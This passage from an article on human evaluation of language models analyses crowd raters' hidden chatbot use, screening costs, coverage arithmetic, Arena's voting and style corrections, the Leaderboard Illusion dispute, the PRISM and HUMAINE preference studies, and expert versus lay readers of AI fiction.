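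Chatbot use may be frequent even where rates of autonomous agents are low, because these tests may miss a person who asks a chatbot for help. In a Prolific pilot reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. One answer included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", but the attempts to copy or paste don't prove that all of those participants used AI.

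None of these studies measured how often raters ask a chatbot which of two outputs is better. The rate probably depends on how long the task takes. A chatbot saves little time when a rater is choosing between two short answers, which takes seconds, but it could save an hour when the rater is comparing two long reports. Expert contractors may be the most tempted, since they often spend hours writing reference answers and grading criteria. No published study seems to have measured how many of them use AI for this work.

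### What the defences catch, and what they cost

The most common defence is to mix in items whose correct answer the evaluator already knows. If a rater must get eight out of ten such paired comparisons right, a random clicker passes 5% of the time, and somebody who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time. But an honest rater who is right 70% of the time passes only 38% of the time, even though that rater's vote is useful in a panel. The known items should therefore be easy enough for anybody who reads them to answer correctly. If ten of every 50 items are checks, a fifth of the rating budget buys no new information. Questions of taste have no known answers, and an evaluator who uses an expert's favourites as the key will remove people for having different tastes.

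Evaluators also ask raters to explain their choices. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* describes this as the best practice until language models could write the explanations. Asking for explanations may now backfire, because writing is the part of the work that people most readily use a chatbot for. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that AI-written answers are also more uniform and more positive than human ones. They can therefore hide differences of opinion.

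Minimum times are easy to get around. Workers told Huang and colleagues that they do something else until the time is up. Blocking copy and paste reduces AI use, but it also removes one of the clues that researchers use to detect it. Directly asking workers not to use AI also had a drawback in the Prolific experiment, because their summaries kept fewer of the essential keywords, even when the researchers counted only summaries that looked human.

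Evaluators need to try tests for AI-written answers on people before relying on them. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried 12 such tests, and more than 16% of verified people failed some of them. An evaluator using those tests would have rejected honest respondents and overestimated the amount of AI. Of the five tests that worked, the best detected typing patterns unlike a person's. An agent designed with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost protects low-paying surveys well, but it is much weaker protection for expert work, where a single task can pay hundreds of dollars.

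Strict identity checks at enrolment make it harder for one person to run many accounts. Researchers get the strongest assurance by watching participants answer live on video, but this takes staff time and intrudes on privacy, and some people will refuse.

### Twelve workers out of 200

The summarisation study by Zhang, Mille and colleagues shows that a strict screen can leave very few workers. After some training, each of the 200 workers judged three summaries on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the source. Of these workers, 62 failed the attention check and another 112 made more than one mistake. The researchers invited the remaining 26 to score 40 more summaries, about an hour's work, and 12 finished.

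Those 12 agreed with one another more than three researchers did on the same task. The screen had found diligent and consistent people, but they matched expert judgements less well than the researchers had hoped and still needed training in correctness.

Screening cost $514 in total, or about $43 for each worker who passed. The cost was low because workers were paid poorly, about $2 an hour for the first test and $7.50 for the second. At $15 an hour, the same screening would cost about $2,570 including fees, or $214 for each worker who passed. If each of them then worked for ten hours, screening would add $21 an hour to the $15 wage.

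This could eliminate the crowd's price advantage. Suppose screening raises raters' accuracy from 70% to 80%. Matching an expert who is right 82% of the time would then take a panel of three raters instead of five. The five unscreened raters cost $75 an hour, the three screened raters $109 and the expert $100. Each screened rater would have to work for about 12 hours before the panel became cheaper than the expert, and for 21 hours before it became cheaper than the five unscreened raters.

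Screening raters less strictly is often better value. Excluding only the workers who failed the attention check raised average agreement on the first test from an alpha of 0.25 to 0.41. If the remaining errors are random, a few extra labels may cost less than searching for better raters.

Screening also narrows the range of people who take part. A rule that requires 1,000 approved tasks selects practised raters, and Mechanical Turk's "Masters" badge excludes everybody who joined after 2019. Nakamura and colleagues aimed for a sample that matched the US census, but also required workers to be native English speakers, have a good approval record and pass every check. Two thirds of their final 165 workers had a university degree, and only 7% had no education beyond high school. We can't tell how much of this came from the screening and how much from who joins such platforms. A narrow range of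 raters hardly matters for checking grammar, but it can matter a lot for finding out what readers like, because attention checks may exclude people who skim, as plenty of real readers do.

### Language models as coders

An evaluator who struggles to keep AI out of crowd labels might prefer to use a model openly. Nakamura and colleagues compared language models with crowd workers on 14 text-classification tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. They gave 13 models and 10 to 13 crowd workers per task the same written rules, then compared the labels with their own. Average agreement with the three researchers, measured by alpha, was 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowd workers. The models came closer to the researchers on 11 of the 14 tasks.

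Both figures are low, partly because half of the texts were the ones on which the models had disagreed most. The 0.199 is also an average for individual workers, whereas the substitution argument depends on pooled labels. A majority vote of ten workers would probably have matched the researchers' labels more closely.

The benchmark was also weak. The three researchers were doctoral students who had not trained together on the tasks, and they agreed no better than chance when recognising emotive rhetoric, one of the tasks. They had also drafted the rules with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models compared, which may have made the rules easier for models to follow. So the result is good evidence that current models apply written rules more like these researchers than a typical screened crowd worker does, but weaker evidence that the models' labels are correct.

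*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for classifying expressions of opinion in TED talks. Linguistics students agreed poorly with one another, while the models did best when compared with a trained linguist. However, none of the students was a native English speaker, and the benchmark came from one person.

In tasks like these, the answer depends on the text and the rule, so it doesn't matter who works it out, but a preference depends on the person who holds it. A model can only predict whether 14-year-olds will enjoy a story, and a publisher has to ask some of them to find out whether the prediction is accurate. Nobody in Nakamura and colleagues' study reported a preference, so the study can't show that a model could replace an audience.

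The same distinction determines how much harm a rater does by secretly using a chatbot. On a coding task, the chatbot may even improve the label, and the main harm is that the evaluator overpays. In the study of TikTok comments by Hakimi and colleagues, crowd labels cost about 80 times as much as a model's. When the task is to report a preference, the evaluator gets a model's guess instead of the human reaction they paid for.

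## Coverage: which tasks and which people the judgements represent

A publisher who wants to know whether 14-year-olds will enjoy a model's stories has to choose which 14-year-olds to ask and which stories to show them. If the publisher asks twenty keen readers from one school about five adventure stories, it learns nothing about reluctant readers or about horror, even if the twenty answer honestly.

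Coverage is the range of tasks, failures and kinds of people that a set of judgements includes. The publisher's judgements cover one kind of task, one kind of person and few failures. If one story in 50 contains a character who dies and later reappears, a sample of five stories has only a 10% chance of including that fault.

Coverage differs from sample size, since another 10,000 ratings from the same school, all of adventure stories, would make the sample larger without widening its coverage. It also differs from representativeness, which means that each group's share of the sample matches its share of the audience. Suppose 2% of readers use a screen reader. A representative sample of 500 contains about ten of them, too few to show what they like. A sample with 250 people from each group covers both groups but isn't representative. If 40% of screen-reader users and 80% of the others enjoy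 a story, the unweighted average in that sample is 60%. Weighting each group by its share of the audience gives 79%. Evaluators can therefore recruit for coverage first and correct the proportions afterwards, but weighting can't show the opinions of a group they didn't ask.

### Faults that occur once in 1,000 outputs

If a fault occurs in a share p of outputs, the chance of meeting it at least once in n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the evaluator needs

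n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, that comes to 2,995. Expert panels usually read far fewer.

| Design | Different outputs read | Chance of meeting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Five doctors all read the same 40 answers | 40 | 4% |
| Five doctors each read 40 different answers | 200 | 18% |
| GDPval's design, for one model | 660 | 48% |
| The number from the formula | 2,995 | 95% |

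GDPval's panel reviews only 660 different outputs because three experts judge each one. A second reader helps only when the first might miss the fault. Having one expert read 2,995 answers would cost about $22,500, at three minutes an answer and $150 an hour.

The formula also assumes that the reader always recognises the fault. If readers notice only a share of faults, p has to be multiplied by that share. Experts who notice 80% of dangerous doses need to read about 3,700 answers, and laypeople who notice 10% need to read about 30,000.

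Experts can avoid most of this work if they know where to look. Suppose the fault appears only in questions about doses for newborns, which make up 1% of requests, and the model gets 10% of those wrong. The fault still occurs once in 1,000 outputs overall, but a paediatrician who tests only those questions has a 95% chance of finding it within 29 answers. This test doesn't measure how often users encounter the fault, because that also depends on how often they ask about doses for newborns. It will also miss any fault the paediatrician didn't think to test for.

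Public voters far outnumber panel members and ask about things no panel would think of, but their votes don't record which fault they found.

### More labels from the same people

An evaluator who wants to cover more people might ask the existing raters to do more work, since that saves recruiting new ones. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proved a limit on what this can achieve. They studied reward models, and asked how far a model's error on its raters' labels can differ from its error across the whole population. With m raters who give n labels each, and many raters, their bound is approximately

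gap ≤ √(2g × (W / n + B) / m)

Here W is the variation within one person's labels, B is the variation from person to person, and g depends only on how certain the evaluator wants to be. Collecting more labels per person shrinks W / n towards zero but does not change B / m, so with a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many labels each one gives.

The same arithmetic applies to a win rate. Suppose people choose model A half the time on average, and their personal rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

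| People | Labels per person | Total labels | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 |

Going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 with the same 20 people gains less than half a point. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different person. Barreto and colleagues accept that this isn't always feasible, and the best number of labels per person also depends on recruitment costs. If finding and screening a person costs as much as 20 labels, the best number in this example is about ten.

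The proof assumes that the raters are a random draw from the population whose preferences matter. A thousand volunteers from a programmers' forum make m large, but they aren't a random draw from that population. The main question about open public voting is whether a very large number of volunteers can make up for the lack of random sampling.

### How Arena collects and adjusts votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is the largest test of open voting. A visitor types a request and receives answers from two anonymous models, according to Arena's *How It Works*. The visitor votes for one answer, and the site then names both models. Arena converts the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry fit. By the end of June 2026, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes.

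Arena covers a much wider range of tasks than a fixed test because visitors bring their own requests. LMArena estimated in 2025 that about 70% of each month's prompts were new, so developers can't prepare answers in advance. Voters also judge replies to their own questions, unlike the stand-in patients in many medical studies. Nobody pays them, so they have no financial reason to pass the work to a chatbot.

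Coverage of people is harder to establish because the voters choose whether to take part. LMArena believes that they include specialists whom labelling firms could not hire, which is surely true of some. Willison (2025), a software developer, describes them as a community of model enthusiasts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Both descriptions could be right, but neither covers occasional users, such as someone who uses a chatbot once a month to write a letter to the council.

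The mix of requests also depends on how Arena obtains the votes. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons, and in May it started counting the votes from them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes involve longer and harder requests and more coding. They also introduced two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model the voter had already been talking to. Arena now corrects for both.

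LMArena made other adjustments in 2025. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) reports that removing over-represented prompts cut about 10% of votes, and that just under 4% came from conversations in which someone tried to make a model reveal its identity. A later filter removes people whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

The correction for style is more ambitious. Arena adds measured features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only feature, the formula would be

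odds that A beats B = (a / b) × cᵈ

where a and b are the models' strengths, d is how much longer A's answer is, and c is the effect of length. The fit can estimate c because A's answer is much longer than B's in some votes and shorter in others. Suppose A wins 60% of votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the usual difference in length would by itself produce odds of 1.5 to 1, A and B are equally strong, and A's lead came from writing more. LMArena later developed a similar correction for emotional tone.

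Such a correction adjusts only for features that somebody has measured. It can also remove real merit, since an answer may be longer because it explains more. The effect of style also varies by task. LMArena found a different pattern for answers that use web search, and in August 2025 it returned to the uncorrected formula for that ranking while it studied the difference.

In November 2025 LMArena added a separate ranking for expert-level prompts. It selects the 5.5% of prompts that show the deepest reasoning and are the most specific, and it sorts prompts into eight occupational fields, such as law and medicine. This can change the result a great deal. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared two models using data from December 2025, with the style correction applied:

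| Model | All prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

A five-point gap is practically a tie, while a 105-point gap means Opus should win about 65% of comparisons. The general ranking would therefore mislead a specialist choosing between the two models. But Arena selects the prompts by their content and doesn't check the voters' qualifications. A detailed question about contract law probably comes from somebody who knows some law, but it could come from a tenant who has pasted in a lease.

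### The Maverick episode and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta released took second place on LMArena's leaderboard. LMArena's statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the site and tightened its rules. Willison also reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that tuning a version to reach the top had been "relatively easy". Zuckerberg said the released version, which had no such tuning, ranked lower. By Meta's account, a developer could gain many places by tuning a model to voters' preferences.

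*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published the same month, audited about two million votes on 243 models and found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 launch, and 16 more on the image leaderboard.

Testing many versions of a model can raise a developer's best score by luck alone. If a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a small real test with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary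 noise. That is correct, but the criticism was that a developer can choose the copy that happened to score higher.

The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores that produced these numbers. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough check supports LMArena's estimate. With 3,000 votes against an equal opponent, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high. Fresh votes after the release would remove that advantage.

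New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. If one of 27 versions suits Arena's voters best, its high score will last. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That holds only if Arena's voters want roughly what the model's eventual users want, which more votes from the same voters can't show.

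*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena pointed out that a language model grades ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have noticed any improvement. It does suggest that a developer with many Arena prompts can prepare a model for the kinds of prompts Arena's visitors write.

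Developers receive unequal amounts of that data. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. LMArena disputed a related figure, saying that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% figure counts only fully open-source models. Adding the researchers' 29.7% for models with public weights brings their total to nearly 39%.

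Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had submitted models to the leaderboard and felt it was at a disadvantage. LMArena was defending its main product. Its later rules address part of the criticism. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a score from private testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. If a developer publishes a score before the release, the released model must be identical to the tested one. Developers may still test several versions, and Arena reports the results to them privately. Willison had asked for a note beside each top model listing the number of versions tested and all their scores, to show readers how much selection contributed to a high rank.

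### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI re-examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake, since the round pan has an area of 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another, the voter preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Surge AI argues that voters skim for about two seconds and reward length, bold type and emojis.

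The two examples are convincing, but the 52% disagreement rate is harder to interpret. If every vote were a choice between two answers, random votes would disagree with Surge AI half the time, so the figure would mean that the votes carried no information about quality as Surge AI judged it. But voters can also declare a tie or reject both answers, and disagreeing with a tie is less serious than preferring the other answer. Some disagreement is normal even among specialists: GDPval's experts disagreed with one another on 29% of comparisons. A second panel with no stake in the result would show how much of the 52% comes from careless voting.

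Surge AI does have a stake, because it sells expert labels, but Arena is also a business. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service, which started in September 2025, had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Arena's chief executive said it competes "for the same dollar" as Surge AI and Mercor. Its customers include the developers whose models it ranks, so it has reasons both to keep them satisfied and to protect the ranking's reputation.

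### Recruited samples: PRISM and HUMAINE

Instead of opening voting to anyone, researchers can choose the participants first. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. In late 2023, the participants talked to 21 models. Some conversations were on any subject they chose, some were about their values, and some were about an issue on which people around them disagree. They saw up to four answers to each opening message and rated each with a slider. They were paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £15,750 in total, so covering many kinds of people can cost much less than hiring experts.

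The results show how much a ranking can depend on the sample, even though the models are now obsolete. Kirk and colleagues applied the same scoring method to Chatbot Arena's votes and found that OpenAI's GPT models ranked clearly lower in PRISM than in Arena. Differences in topic may explain this, since Arena's visitors asked more about coding and practical tasks. Zephyr, a small model, did well on controversial topics but poorly in open conversation. Mistral 7B, also small, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Some of these shifts may be noise, because the regional groups were small and even random samples of 100 people produced unstable rankings.

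Kirk and colleagues also let different samples of people choose a model for everybody else. A model chosen only by men suited other people less well. The model chosen by 100 white Americans suited the US population slightly better on average than the one chosen by a representative 100, but suited non-white people worse. No model came close to pleasing everybody. In the US sample, the most popular model was the first choice in 45% of the conversation openings in which it appeared, compared with the 25% expected by chance among four answers.

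HUMAINE covers two countries in depth, whereas PRISM covered many thinly. For HUMAINE, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026) recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US to compare 28 models. They set up 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics within each country, with similar numbers of comparisons in each. Participants chose their own subject, sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at once, and then compared them on four qualities and overall. The study collected 119,890 verdicts, five per comparison, so each person made just over one comparison on average, which is close to the split that Barreto and colleagues recommend.

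Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a probability of about 96% that it really was the best-liked. Below it, the ranking depended on who was judging, and age mattered most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The figure was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral model shows the effect:

| Age group | Magistral's rank in the US | Magistral's rank in the UK |
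|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 1st | 2nd |
| 55 and over | 5th | 10th |

Chance accounts for part of every shift. With about 2,000 comparisons in a group, each model appears in roughly 140, giving a margin of about eight percentage points on its win rate. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate, so a small change in votes could move them several places. But the age, ethnic and political groups were of similar size, so noise alone would probably not make age stand out so clearly.

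HUMAINE's statistical method adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it can miss a preference specific to a combination of these, such as one held only by older Black conservatives. People over 55 who take paid studies online may also be more comfortable with computers than most people their age, so the real gap between generations could be wider than the measured one.

All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to such participants. Prolific's business benefits from a finding that evaluators need carefully recruited groups. The company has published the data, so others can test the result, and Kirk and colleagues, a mostly academic team, had already found differences between groups.

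### What an average ranking leaves out

After collecting the votes, Petrova and colleagues weighted them to match the census, which stops an over-recruited group from dominating. The result is still an average, and an average can put a model first that a large group dislikes. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, illustrate this with three imaginary models and two groups of users:

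| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 or model 2 | 80% choose model 1 | 80% choose model 1 |
| Model 2 or model 3 | 80% choose model 2 | 80% choose model 2 |
| Model 1 or model 3 | 80% choose model 1 | 20% choose model 1 |

If 70% of the votes come from English speakers, model 1 beats model 3 with 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. It also beats model 2, so it comes first, although four out of five Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to it. If the English share falls to 40%, model 1 gets only 44% against model 3 and loses. The winner depends on the mix of voters, even when their preferences and the models stay the same, which is why a change in how Arena gathers votes can move its scores.

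A maximal lottery replaces the ranking with a random draw. It gives each model a probability, chosen so that no rival would beat the drawn model in more than half of all votes on average. With 70% English speakers, it always picks model 1, so Spanish speakers fare no better than under the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which makes the worst result in any group as good as possible. In this example, it picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. Spanish speakers then prefer the drawn model to model 3 in 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 80% = 40% of cases, up from 20%, while English speakers' worst result falls from 50% to 40%.

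Khalaf and colleagues then divided real Arena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery always selected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its selections among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, and did better in the worst-served group. These groups may not differ in taste. A model that writes clumsy Spanish will lose votes on Spanish prompts even if all voters want the same qualities in an answer, so the split mixes coverage of people with coverage of tasks.

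Few companies would choose a chatbot for their customers at random, and those that know something about each user don't need to. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Any single answer disappoints at least 49% of them, whereas a system that knows each person's preference could satisfy everyone. An evaluator who has to publish one ranking can report each model's worst result for any group beside its average.

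## When experts and ordinary readers prefer different things

The argument for substituting several non-experts for one expert first assumes that each question has one right answer. Without a right answer, neither group's accuracy can be measured, so nobody can work out how many non-experts equal one expert. The same text can raise both questions that have one right answer and questions that don't.

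People can judge a story on its correctness, its craft or their own taste. A ghost story set in London during the Second World War contains a factual mistake if the heroine travels on the Victoria line, which opened in 1968, even if every reader misses it. If the characters explain the plot to one another in long speeches, that is a matter of craft, and most editors would call the writing clumsy, though a few might defend it. Finding ghost stories boring is a matter of taste, and no editor can tell a reader that she is wrong to feel that way.

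| | Typical question | Whose judgement is the target | What a split vote means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is this true? | Nobody's: the facts decide, and raters only help to find them | Somebody is wrong |
| Craft | Does the dialogue work? | People who know what this kind of writing can do | Some raters missed something, or they hold different standards |
| Taste | Did you enjoy it? | The intended audience | Readers differ |

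If a form asks only "Which is better?", an expert may answer about craft and an ordinary reader about taste.

### Trained and general readers of the same texts

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave experts and ordinary readers the same texts. They paid 28 writers $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author. Nearly all the writers came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, and the 50 authors they imitated included Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, with 20 sample passages by the author. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on each author's books.

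The 28 writers and a group of 516 college-educated people from Prolific then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. In some comparisons they chose the better-written passage. In others they also saw the author's original text and chose the passage closer to its style. The writers never judged their own work. Together, the two groups made 10,920 choices. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI text.

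| AI text and question | Trained readers: odds ratio | Chose AI | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio | Chose AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

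The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. The statistical model counts each comparison twice, once for each text, which roughly squares the odds. Trained readers chose the fine-tuned text for quality 58% of the time, which is odds of 1.37 to 1, or about 1.87 when squared. They chose the human text for quality about 2.7 times as often as the prompted models' text, though the paper describes "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing.

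Trained and general readers disagreed about which text was better written when the AI text came from prompted models. Both groups liked the AI text more after the models were fine-tuned, but general readers still liked it more than trained readers did. The average for prompted models also combines very different results. Trained readers chose Claude's passages for quality 43% of the time, but those of GPT-4o and Gemini only 19%.

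The trained readers had also written the human passages. Although they never judged their own, they were judging work by people from similar programmes and may have favoured habits those programmes teach. This could explain part of their preference for human writing over the prompted models' texts, but not why they chose the fine-tuned texts more often than their colleagues' work. A panel of editors who had written none of the passages would be a better test.

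The trained readers' preference for the fine-tuned texts on quality is also less certain than the published range of 52% to 64% suggests, because that range accounts for one reader judging many pairs but not for several readers judging the same pair. The three trained readers largely agreed with one another (kappa 0.67), so their verdicts on the same pair are not independent evidence. The formula applied earlier to GDPval gives a margin of about nine points for 90 pairs, so the 58% could arise even if trained readers had no overall preference. The true margin is probably wider, because the 90 pairs contain only 30 AI passages, one per author. The general readers' 70% preference is much more certain, with a margin of about four points by the same formula.

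All the models date from 2024. The human passages were young writers' imitations of famous authors, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone prefers GPT-4o's writing to Han Kang's own.

### The reasons readers gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined how the trained readers and a smaller group of 131 general readers explained their choices in writing. General readers praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and discussed the narrator's point of view, particular images and how sentences produced an effect. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long". Wallace is known for long sentences, so this reader's dislike of them is poor evidence that the imitation failed.

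Several weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them which of the texts were AI-generated. Some writers were distressed, and one had "doubts about my own grasp over language". Another had judged mainly on readability and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. So trained readers can also reward fluency when they judge short passages quickly. The interviews can't show how common these reactions are among writers in general. Each writer had received 15 pairs in advance that almost anyone would find discouraging. In ten, a judge had preferred AI text to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred AI text to somebody else's.

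### Low agreement is not proof of guessing

The two papers interpret the general readers' low agreement differently, although Chakrabarty and Dhillon worked on both. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* calls the general readers "inconsistent" and recommends experts for such tasks. The larger study attributes the low agreement to "inherently diverse tastes". Kappa can't show which interpretation is right, because it can be zero even when a group has a real preference.

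Suppose every reader has a 60% chance of choosing the AI text on every pair. Two readers both choose it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, and both choose the human text in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. They therefore agree 52% of the time. Chance agreement is also 52%, since each reader chooses the AI text 60% of the time overall, so

kappa = (0.52 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0

Yet the group clearly prefers the AI text. In 1,000 independent choices, readers would pick it about 600 times, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Kappa is zero because the chance that a reader prefers the AI text is the same for every pair, so knowing one reader's choice on a pair doesn't help predict another's.

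Several kinds of crowd would produce these figures. Showing people the same pair again, after long enough for them to forget their first answer, can help distinguish these crowds.

| What lies behind the 60% | Two readers agree | A reader repeats the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of readers always prefer the AI text, and 40% always prefer the human text | 52% | 100% |
| Every reader leans slightly towards the AI text and decides afresh each time | 52% | 52% |
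| 20% of readers always prefer the AI text, and the rest guess | 52% | 60% |

A publisher would want to know which kind of crowd it has. The first kind has two groups of readers who want different books, and the publisher could serve both. In the third kind, most readers can't tell the texts apart or don't care.

Vote shares are also evidence of whether readers were guessing. Readers who only guess will choose the AI text half the time if its position is random. The general readers chose the prompted models' texts for quality 57% of the time, and the published margin puts the true figure between about 55% and 59%, so they can't all have been guessing. They chose those texts for style 51% of the time, which makes guessing harder to rule out. Chakrabarty and colleagues also required written reasons and flagged people for possible exclusion if their reasons were generic. This helps to catch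 careless readers, but a person can invent a sensible reason for a guess.

Another test is whether a person's earlier choices predict later ones. The 516 general readers made about 18 choices each, so an analyst could check whether some of them consistently favour plain prose and others ornate prose. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to images, training a model to infer a person's taste from pictures they have liked or disliked. But most of its users are simulations with assigned tastes, so it is weak evidence about how consistent real people are. People with something in common may also agree more with one another than with everyone else, as the age groups in the HUMAINE study did, a pattern that guessing would not produce.

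Nor does a low kappa make a group's verdict useless. If two panels of k readers judge the same pairs, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between the panels' average verdicts:

correlation = k × kappa / (1 + (k − 1) × kappa)

In the quality comparisons with prompted models, 19 general readers judged each pair. Their kappa was 0.08, which implies a correlation of 0.62 between the average verdicts of two such panels. Three trained readers, with a kappa of 0.41, reach 0.68. The two kinds of panel may also cost about the same. Trained readers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, so three of them cost $22.50 per comparison. General readers earned about $15 an hour, so 19 of them cost the same if each takes just under five minutes. Either panel can give a fairly repeatable verdict, but the two will often disagree.

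### Why studies of AI stories conflict

Some studies find that readers prefer AI stories to human ones, and others find the opposite. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suggest that differences between readers explain much of the conflict. They combined five sets of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. They then trained a separate program for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and grouped readers by the features that mattered most in predicting their choices.

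The participants fell into two groups, although the programs had no information about anyone's training. Most lay readers were in a group that cared most about sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. They tended to like rich language that was still easy to read. Most critics and professional writers were in the other group, which cared more about range of themes, sentence rhythm and emotional variation. Literature students were split between the two.

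The studies also differed in what people read. Lay readers preferred the AI text in 58% of cases when the texts were film synopses by a small model and by average writers. Critics preferred it in 13% of cases when the texts were by GPT-4 and the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. The lowest figure, 2%, comes from *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), which gave creative-writing experts stories by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 alongside stories from *The New Yorker*. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the experts' tests of creativity, while the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%.

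In these data, critics mostly read work by excellent human writers, and lay readers mostly read work by ordinary ones. A feature can matter to a prediction only if it varies among the stories a person has read, so the two types may partly reflect differences in what people read. The study of 50 authors gave both groups the same passages and still found a difference between trained and general readers. That makes the explanation by Marco and colleagues more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the particular features they identified.

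Marco and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which ordinary readers preferred AI poems even to those by canonical poets such as Shakespeare. That year, critics ranked Pron's stories above GPT-4's. These results don't contradict each other, because the judges and the kind of writing were different. Both involve models that are now obsolete.

### The newspaper quiz

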